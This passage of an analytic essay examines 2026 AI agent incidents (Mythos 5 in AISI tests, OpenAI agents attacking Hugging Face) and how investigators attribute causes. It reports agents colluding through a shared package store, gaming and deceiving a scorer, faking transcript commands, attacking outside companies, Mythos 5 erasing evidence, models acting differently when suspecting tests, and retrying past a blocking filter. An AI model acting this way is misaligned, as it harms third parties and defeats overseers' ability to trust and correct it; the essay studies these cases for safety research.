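Two of the low figures may understate the risk. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it expected the attack to fail, so a more capable model with the same dispositions might go ahead. Opus 4.8 reached the length limit in 153 of its 200 runs and might have done more in longer runs.

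Anthropic's newer models clearly did much better than Mythos 5. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic thinks better alignment training may be part of the reason. AISI is less sure, since the newer models may have behaved well because they suspected their alignment was being tested. Mythos 5 raised that suspicion unprompted in only 2% of runs, and the newer models did so much more often.

Suppose Opus 5 attacked as often as Mythos 5 (60% of the time) when it suspected nothing, and never when it suspected a test. By a rough calculation, it would have to suspect a test in more than 98% of its runs to bring its attack rate down to 1%. That seems unlikely, so some of the improvement is probably real. But a model can suspect a test without writing that down. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 what the exercise was for, 45% of its answers identified a test of alignment, though it had mentioned this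 unprompted in only 2% of runs.

The improvement also depends on where a run starts. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 almost never tried to deliver an attack in the simulated challenges, but both often continued Mythos 5's attack when AISI placed them in the middle of it. Of the models AISI reports on in detail, only Opus 5.5 never continued the attack, which AISI thinks may be partly because it more often suspected it was being tested.

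OpenAI's models moved in the opposite direction. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that the newer model attempted such attacks more often than its predecessors. Suspicion could bias this result the other way, because a model that thinks nothing is real may attack more freely. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that the replies it received were fabricated. AISI nevertheless advises testers to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation. A model can be wrong about this, as Mythos 5 was when it said that a real person was part of a simulation.

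### OpenAI's agents and the attack on Hugging Face

About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reconstructed the incident in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

On 8 July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden string called a flag. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. Some had tasks that were unintentionally impossible because the flaw could not be exploited in practice. Many of these agents looked for ways to cheat, noticed that they shared a store of software packages with others, and began leaving messages in it. About 1,200 agents eventually exchanged more than 70,000 messages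 and files there.

Within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without solving the tasks. But they believed the scoring system would read their transcripts and reject any flag they had not earned, so they organised large projects to deceive the scorer or alter the records. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of one of these projects. METR concludes that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never switched on the check they feared, so the agents could have submitted the calculated flags and passed.

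Hugging Face's forensic analysis counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes the goal as stealing test solutions, a natural reading of those actions. METR reached a different view after reading the agents' reasoning, which the victim of an attack doesn't normally see.

This incident meets the strict definition more easily than AISI's. METR found that agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their task, whereas in AISI's incident Mythos 5 kept insisting that its victim was simulated. At least one agent refused to join. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, a copy of METR's investigation on the forum LessWrong, quotes that agent calling another agent's activity malicious.

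The causes are harder to separate because the impossible tasks, the shared store and the false belief about the scorer may each have been necessary. To estimate how much the impossible tasks mattered, an investigator would compare agents that had them with agents that did not. METR's analysis covers only agents that used the message board, so it provides little information about agents that met the same obstacle and gave up.

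### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI first invited the investigators for two days at the end of July. After they questioned how the company had put together the data they received, it invited them back for two more days. When they then pointed out that the data were incomplete, it invited them a third time and supplied a broader set of transcripts. The findings rely heavily on that later material, so the inquiry would have been much weaker if it had ended after the first visit.

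OpenAI also limited the scope to seven questions about events between 26 June and 13 July. Almost all the transcripts the investigators read dated from 7 July or later. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the activity leading up to the breach began in May. METR says the scope excluded earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, and the company's internal investigation and planned remedies. The investigators could therefore describe the agents' thinking in July, but not how training had produced it.

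The evidence also had problems. The investigators had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and gave much of the reading to AI agents that they call "often-unreliable". One classifier was so poor at distinguishing attempts to trick the scorer from attempts to tamper with logs that the investigators merged the two categories. Some of the agents under investigation had also found a way to make a transcript show a different command from the one they ran, and about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained such substitutions. All the substitutions they found were small in scale, but they may have missed others.

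OpenAI could also remove any non-public information before publication. The investigators' private report had more than 100 quotations from chains of thought. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public report, so the investigators paraphrased others. They state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the report says so. Readers cannot check this, though METR had an obvious reason to object if it were untrue.

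METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, for its analysis and experiments. METR also acknowledges that its work depends on good relations with AI companies, and that its investigators knew a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outside investigators. They say this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. They deserve credit for disclosing this conflict of interest, which any investigator who needs a company's invitation will have.

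### What access an inquiry needs

The investigators had different strengths:

| | AISI on Mythos 5 | Anthropic on Mythos 5 | METR on OpenAI's agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | Unredacted | Unredacted | Unredacted, selected by OpenAI |
| Training records | None | Its own | Earlier training incidents out of scope |
| Control over publication | AISI | Anthropic | METR, after OpenAI's redactions |
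| Possible bias | Ran the test that failed | Sells the model | Needs future invitations |

Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favoured models that reason their way to whatever conclusion helps them finish a task. They call their evidence indirect because they had no information about how Anthropic trained Mythos 5. Anthropic has that information, but it also has the strongest interest in the answer. None of the three inquiries was both independent and informed by training records.

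*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), by Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, sets out what investigators should be able to obtain. It divides the causes of incidents into three types: features of the system, such as its training data; the context, such as hostile instructions planted in what the agent reads; and errors in the agent's reasoning, such as misunderstanding a request. To tell them apart, investigators need logs of the agent's activity, access to the system and its documentation, and details of the tools the agent used. Much of this is too sensitive to publish, so the paper recommends that companies keep it and provide it to investigators on request.

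By that standard, METR had good logs but little information about the system's origins. The Decoder reports that METR had called for independent investigations into the root causes of such misbehaviour before it published its findings. METR's account of the OpenAI inquiry shows that it most valued early entry, unredacted transcripts, a broad data set, unusually generous limits on running models, and staff with time to answer questions. Early entry matters because companies can be slow to notice problems. At least a week passed between the first problematic behaviour and OpenAI's discovery that its own models were behind the hack, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

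One reader on LessWrong thought OpenAI's terms were far too restrictive and blamed the company, not METR. The reader wanted investigators to have editorial independence and the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, and suggested that the law should require this for sufficiently serious incidents if companies do not agree to it. Crash investigators do not need an airline's invitation, so they have less reason to worry about being invited again.

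METR's terms for investigating Anthropic's four incidents were more generous than those at OpenAI. Anthropic agreed to give METR wide access to transcripts for eight weeks, with a possible extension, and to let staff share confidential information with it. AISI, a public body, is also giving METR the transcripts of its own incident so that METR can independently check AISI's account of its mistake.

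## Where the AI inquiries match climate attribution and where they do not

Climate scientists and investigators of AI incidents both ask how often something would happen with and without a suspected cause. Their methods compare as follows:

| | Climate attribution | AI incident inquiries |
|---|---|---|
| Event definition | Region, duration, variable and threshold | Type of harmful act, and the point where a replay starts |
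| Counterfactual | A world with less greenhouse gas | An edited transcript, or a different model |
| Number of runs | Usually 10 to 100 simulations, sometimes thousands | Usually 25 to 150 replays, sometimes 1,000 |
| Validity of the model | An imitation of the atmosphere, tested against records | The system itself, in partly imitated surroundings |
| Background rate | Decades of measurements | Mostly unknown |
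| Speed | Days, following a published protocol | Days for a first verdict, weeks for a tested one |

AI investigators have a big advantage over climate scientists because they can rerun the system itself. A climate model too coarse to represent mountains may get Boulder's rain wrong, whereas investigators who run a copy of Mythos 5 only have to imitate its surroundings.

This works only if someone has kept the model and its records. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists the full message history and a snapshot of the files as the minimum, but even these cannot restore the live websites a model used. The record of a model's reasoning may also be second-hand. According to The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers*, a smaller model summarises Mythos 5's chain of thought, and during AISI's July incident the smaller model refused at one point to continue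 because the plan involved deceiving people.

Climate scientists can measure the cause independently of the event. Instruments record carbon dioxide whether or not there is a heatwave, and physics predicts roughly what extra carbon dioxide should do. Nobody has a comparable instrument for measuring a model's recklessness, or a theory that predicts how much more often a reckless model should attack strangers.

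Climate scientists are also less likely to have to retract findings they produce quickly. World Weather Attribution's estimates for the Northwest heatwave held up in peer review, while Anthropic's July verdict lasted less than six weeks. One reason is that World Weather Attribution had already decided which tests a result must pass. AISI also published within about a week, but it left open what the model had known, so it had less to retract. By then The Record was already reporting as fact that Anthropic's model had "mistakenly believed" it was staying within its limits.

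### How rare were the incidents?

The background rate depends heavily on which runs are in the denominator:

| Runs searched | Runs with unauthorised actions | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's challenge, 122 runs | 10 | 1 in 12 |
| Anthropic's first search, about 141,000 security tests | 6 | 1 in 23,500 |
| Anthropic's wider search, about 481 million transcripts | 7 | 1 in 69 million |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because AISI counted milder acts than Anthropic. In most of the 481 million transcripts, the model probably also had no reason to attack anyone. The wider search could have missed cases too, because Claude reviewed only the 9.2 million transcripts that Anthropic's automated filter selected.

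The most useful rate would cover runs in which a model had an open connection and no permitted way to finish its task. AISI's challenge comes closest, though its prompts ruled out the intended solution in only some runs. AISI has begun searching about 40,000 of its older test runs for similar behaviour, which should help.

### Probability ratios from replays

Opus 4.7 acted against the real company in 69% of replays, and in 23% when the company's system displayed a banner forbidding access. Treating the missing banner as the cause gives:

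PR = 0.69/0.23 = 3

FAR = 1 − 0.23/0.69 = 0.67

About two-thirds of the attacks would therefore not have happened if the banner had been there. The published percentages imply 48 replays in each condition, which gives a 95% range of about 1.7 to 5.2 for the ratio.

The event definition affects the result here, as it did for the Russian heatwave. In most of the 69%, the model only read pages or data. If the event is limited to more serious actions, such as changing data or trying to get around a login, the rates are 20.8% and 2.1%. The ratio rises to 10 and FAR to 0.90, but these rates probably come from only 10 replays and one replay, so the range for the ratio is wide, from about 1.3 to 75.

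These replays resemble storyline studies, which take the weather pattern as given. Each began when Opus 4.7 had just found the company, so the 69% is not the chance that a whole session ends in an attack. The starting point hardly matters for the banner, because a model cannot see a banner until it has found the site. But a rule in the original prompt might stop the model from looking for other targets at all, and a replay that starts later would miss that benefit.

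Starting the replay so late also makes the cause look more sufficient, because the other conditions are already in place, such as a failed search for the flag and a real company with almost the same name. The probability of sufficiency for the missing banner is 1 − 0.31/0.77, or 0.60, whereas it was under 0.01 for warming and the 2003 heatwave.

Calculating FAR for the open internet connection requires no replays, because without the connection the models could not have reached anyone outside. P0 is therefore zero and FAR is 1. But the connection was far from sufficient to cause an incident. Anthropic's first search covered tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and only 6 of about 141,000 ended in one of the three incidents.

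### Why the shares add up to more than one

For Opus 4.7, the open connection has a FAR of 1 and the missing banner has a FAR of 0.67. An operator's note prohibiting access stopped every attack, so the absence of such a note also has a FAR of 1. The three FARs add up to 2.67.

The shares can add up to more than 1 because one attack can have several necessary causes. About 69 of 100 replays end in an attack. All 69 need the connection, and about 46 also need the banner to be missing, so adding the two shares counts those 46 twice. For the same reason, the shares for warming and dry soil in the Russian heatwave add up to 1.63.

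FAR therefore cannot divide the blame between Anthropic, its contractor and the model, though it can show which single change would have prevented the most harm. Closing the connection would have prevented all of it, as Anthropic accepts. But the company also wants its models to behave well when such protections fail, and a FAR of 1 for the connection doesn't show whether the models would.

### Which model should stand in for an aligned one?

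To estimate how much a model's disposition contributed to an incident, investigators need a version of the model without that disposition. They usually substitute another model. In Anthropic's simulated security exercise, Mythos 5 did severe harm in 82% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in 33%, so using Mythos 5.1 as the substitute gives a PR of 2.5 and a FAR of 0.60. The FAR is 0.85 with Sonnet 5, which did severe harm in 12% of runs, and 0.52 with Opus 4.8, which did so in 39%.

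The choice matters even more in replays of the original incidents. Anthropic placed newer models just before the harmful step and let them take one turn. The percentages are approximate:

| Incident | Original model went ahead | Mythos 5.1 went ahead | FAR | Opus 5 went ahead | FAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 77% | 15% | 0.81 | 0% | 1 |
| Opus 4.7 | 83% | 18% | 0.78 | 52% | 0.37 |
| Research model | 100% | 25% | 0.75 | 100% | 0 |

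The research model's disposition looks like a major cause when the comparison is Mythos 5.1, but irrelevant when it is Opus 5. Climate scientists also disagree about counterfactuals, such as how many degrees to subtract from a heatwave, but they agree that the counterfactual world has less greenhouse gas. There is no similar agreement about what an aligned Mythos 5 would be like.

Replacing the model also changes much more than alignment, because it brings in every difference in what the two models learned. A newer model may be more skilled, for example, or may more often detect that it is in a test. By comparison, adding a banner changes one thing in the transcript.

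Anthropic's exercise shows one way this complicates the result. Every model that did severe harm had first concluded that the situation was fake in some way. The newer models reached that conclusion less often, and they were also less likely to do harm once they had reached it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rates break down like this:

- Mythos 5 concludes that the exercise is fake in 95% of runs and does harm in 86% of those, which gives 82%.
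- Mythos 5.1 concludes that it is fake in 60% of runs and does harm in 55% of those, which gives 33%.

If Mythos 5 kept its own beliefs but acted on them as Mythos 5.1 does, it would do harm in about 52% of runs (0.95 × 0.55). That gives its conduct a FAR of 0.36, compared with 0.60 when its beliefs change too. The exercise was in fact a simulation, so some of the 0.60 may reflect a difference in how easily the two models recognized one.

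### Is "misalignment" only a name for the behaviour?

A more basic objection to all of these calculations is that investigators call a model misaligned because it attacked a stranger, and then explain the attack by its misalignment. In a Molière comedy, a student doctor similarly explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", which just means a power to cause sleep. If misalignment is only another name for the behaviour, it cannot have a probability ratio, because nobody can remove it and then test how likely the behaviour is without it.

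The objection that this reasoning is circular holds for any verdict based on the incident alone. It fails when researchers measure the disposition outside the incident, or deliberately change it, and then check whether the harm changes too, because that test could show the explanation is wrong.

Anthropic's scores for biased reasoning come close to the first kind of test. Six of the models it scored also took the sandbox test and the security exercise. In the published averages, their bias scores correlate at roughly 0.9 with how often they tried to leave a sandbox during ordinary programming work, so the score is related to behavior in a different kind of task. But its correlation with severe harm in the security exercise is close to zero, mainly because Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 had high bias scores but did severe harm less often than the other four.

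Six models from one company provide very little data, and the newer ones may be better on both tests for some unrelated reason. Anthropic built the scenarios behind these scores after the incident, and had not tracked biased reasoning closely before. Choosing what to measure after seeing the damage has the same drawback as drawing a study region around a heatwave that has already happened.

Training experiments are stronger evidence, because the researchers set the cause themselves. Anthropic trained a version of Opus 4.8 to cheat, and it carried out a simulated attack in 38% of runs (range roughly 26% to 52%). The ordinary version never did, so the training has a FAR of 1 in that experiment. Conversely, extra alignment training lowered the bias score of a partly trained copy of Mythos 5.

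Neither experiment used the real incident. The most direct test would be to replay it with both the released Mythos 5 and the unreleased version whose training included early alignment tasks. That would come close to giving P1 and P0 for a single training decision, although the training also differed in one other way. Anthropic's assessment does not include such a test.

The circularity objection is a good reason to distrust the word "misalignment" on its own, but a model's dispositions can still cause incidents. Researchers can test whether biased reasoning made a particular attack more likely. Calling that bias "misalignment" adds only that nobody wanted the model to have it.

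### One incident, two verdicts

Even when everyone agrees on the facts, the two definitions of misalignment can give different answers. When the researchers paused Opus 4.7 during its attack and asked what the system was, it gave these probabilities on average:

- 27% that someone had built the system for the exercise
- 47% that it belonged to a real company that had agreed to take part
- 25% that it belonged to a real company with no connection to the exercise

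Under the broad definition, Opus 4.7 was misaligned, because nobody wanted a model that attacks a company without checking whether it has permission.

Under the strict definition, whether the attack was misalignment depends on what counts as knowing. Opus 4.7 thought the attack was more likely than not allowed, which makes it a mistake. But it saw a one in four chance that it was breaking into a stranger's system. A human security tester who thought that and carried on would be reckless, and a strict definition that covers recklessness would make this misalignment. The model gave these estimates because researchers asked for them, so it may never have weighed the risk while it was working.

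An early version of Opus 4.6 is a clearer case. It never concluded that the systems it attacked most likely belonged to an unrelated third party, and it always said it had permission. Its behavior was a mistake under the strict definition, but its failure to check can still count as misalignment under the broad one.

The distinction affects which safeguards are enough. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* points out that a simple filter that blocks destructive actions until a user approves them may be enough for a confused model. But a model that means to do harm will look for a way around it.

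Anthropic tested one of its filters on the transcripts. It would have blocked 55% of Opus 4.7's actions, and in a limited number of replays the model generally stopped attacking the real company after a block. It would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions, but that model often tried something similar again, though only with simple changes. Trying again doesn't prove that Mythos 5 knew it was doing wrong, since a model that thinks it is in a game might do the same. But the filter worked less well on Mythos 5, and calling both models "misaligned" would hide that difference.

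### What the incidents say about more capable systems

World Weather Attribution can estimate how common a heatwave will be at 2°C of global warming, because the physics will be the same. AI investigators have no comparable basis for prediction. Each new model is trained differently, so an attribution for one can be out of date within months. Sonnet 5, the sixth model that Anthropic lists for its security exercise, was the safest of all, although extrapolating from the first five, which end with Mythos 5, would have suggested that it would be very dangerous.

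Findings about what causes misbehavior may stay true for longer than findings about how often it happens. If rewarding a model for cheating makes it more willing to attack outsiders, that could well be true of the next model too. Greater ability would also make the same disposition more harmful. A model that attempts an attack in 60% of runs does damage in 6% of runs if one attempt in ten succeeds, and in 54% if nine in ten succeed.

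There is less evidence that today's incidents foreshadow an AI system pursuing power for itself. In its own four incidents, Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned task and no attempt to hide what the models had done. AISI's incident is more worrying because, according to The Record, Mythos 5 rewrote the project's history to remove the evidence after a developer noticed the harmful code. But it appears to have done this to finish the exercise.

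AISI concluded in August that the summer's incidents pointed to "a shift in the risk landscape", because capable agents can cause harm in internal research even when nobody is misusing them. That is a fair inference from several incidents in different organisations, but it is harder to infer a probability of catastrophe from them. Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI threatens humanity's existence within a decade at more than 10%, according to Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026). Someone who starts at 10% should move to about 18% if incidents like these are twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not, and should stay at 10% if they are equally likely in both. Replays of one model cannot show which of these assumptions is right.

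Future incidents may also be harder to attribute. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* predicts that model forensics will work on powerful systems but not on superintelligence. A capable model that meant harm would probably act where it had an innocent excuse, and it might recognise the follow-up tests. Investigators depend on a readable chain of thought to get their first ideas about a cause. Even a tool that correctly answered every yes-or-no question about a model would not replace the chain of thought, because investigators would still have to think of the right question. Without Opus 4.5's chain of thought, for example, nobody would have asked whether it had mistaken defamatory search results for a planted attack.

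Anthropic thinks current training methods can probably correct the specific faults it found, but it calls aligning extremely powerful models an unsolved problem.

### What the incidents did to public opinion

No controlled study appears to have tested how news of the 2026 incidents changed people's minds. The nearest experiment, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), asked people in seven countries to choose between designs for AI regulation but did not vary what they read about incidents. It found that people who see AI as a high risk support regulation more, but as with climate policy, this doesn't show which attitude came first.

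That leaves ordinary opinion polls. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems on 16 July, OpenAI identified its own models as the source on 21 July, and Anthropic and AISI disclosed their incidents over the following two weeks. In May, before any of this, 71% of Americans already thought AI was developing too fast (YouGov, 2026). *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), an October report on a different poll, put the figure at 64%. Different pollsters get different answers, so the lower figure isn't evidence that worry fell, but it doesn't show a surge either.

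Comparing polls by the same pollster is safer. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, "little changed" from March. This is probably the best evidence that the incidents did not change general opinion much, though a question about daily life may be a poor measure of worry about AI agents that break into companies. The same poll found that 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Asked to choose, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents acting on their own.

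In Reuters/Ipsos polls, the share of Americans who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest since polling on the question began in March. This rise can't be clearly attributed to the incidents. Both polls came after the July disclosures, and with about 1,300 people in each, chance alone could produce a gap of nearly four points. Other events in September may also have affected opinion, as AI companies called for slower development and an Anthropic researcher resigned over the danger to humanity.

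In August, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reported that about half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI. According to TechSpot, the survey ran from 22 to 28 June, before anyone had disclosed the incidents, so the figure is not a reaction to the summer's news, though it is easy to mistake for one.

Liberals and conservatives may be starting to divide over AI, as they did over global warming. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals with this worry rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% now, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. The change took place over three years, so the incidents can explain at most part of it.

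Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers two surveys of about 1,300 Americans each, and the second ended on 19 July, two days before OpenAI's disclosure. Researchers could still make a good before-and-after comparison by repeating the questions, although they could not separate the effect of the incidents from that of other news.

An experiment could test whether the explanations affect readers' views. One group might read only what Mythos 5 did, a second Anthropic's July explanation, and a third the September one. If the effects were as small as in the first American heatwave experiment (d = 0.17), each group would need about 540 people for an 80% chance of detecting a difference. That experiment's effect on support for government action was smaller (d = 0.07), and detecting an effect of that size would take about 3,200 people per group.

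### What experts and politicians did

For experts, the evidence is mostly individual statements and changes in practice. AISI now requires its testers to justify internet access instead of granting it by default. Anthropic has added an unsolvable security exercise to its pre-release tests. Its researchers still sometimes disagreed about how to interpret the evidence, including what it means for a model to hold a belief.

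A recent US bill shows the risk of inferring causes from headlines. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow them or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The sponsors cited the attack on Hugging Face, but the draft is dated 13 July, three days before anyone disclosed the attack (Virtualization & Cloud Review, 2026). Moran had also introduced a bill on reporting AI incidents in late June.

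The incidents therefore did not prompt the draft, though they may have improved its chances of passing. In August, Lieu said the hacks made it urgent to pass the bill that year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026)).

The bill also would not require officials to answer the hardest question in these inquiries, which is whether the model knew it was doing wrong. According to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*, the government could intervene after a loss of control, or after "unintended conduct" that caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) reports that companies would also have to preserve forensic records after AI-driven attacks. Those records could give investigators what they need to replay an incident.
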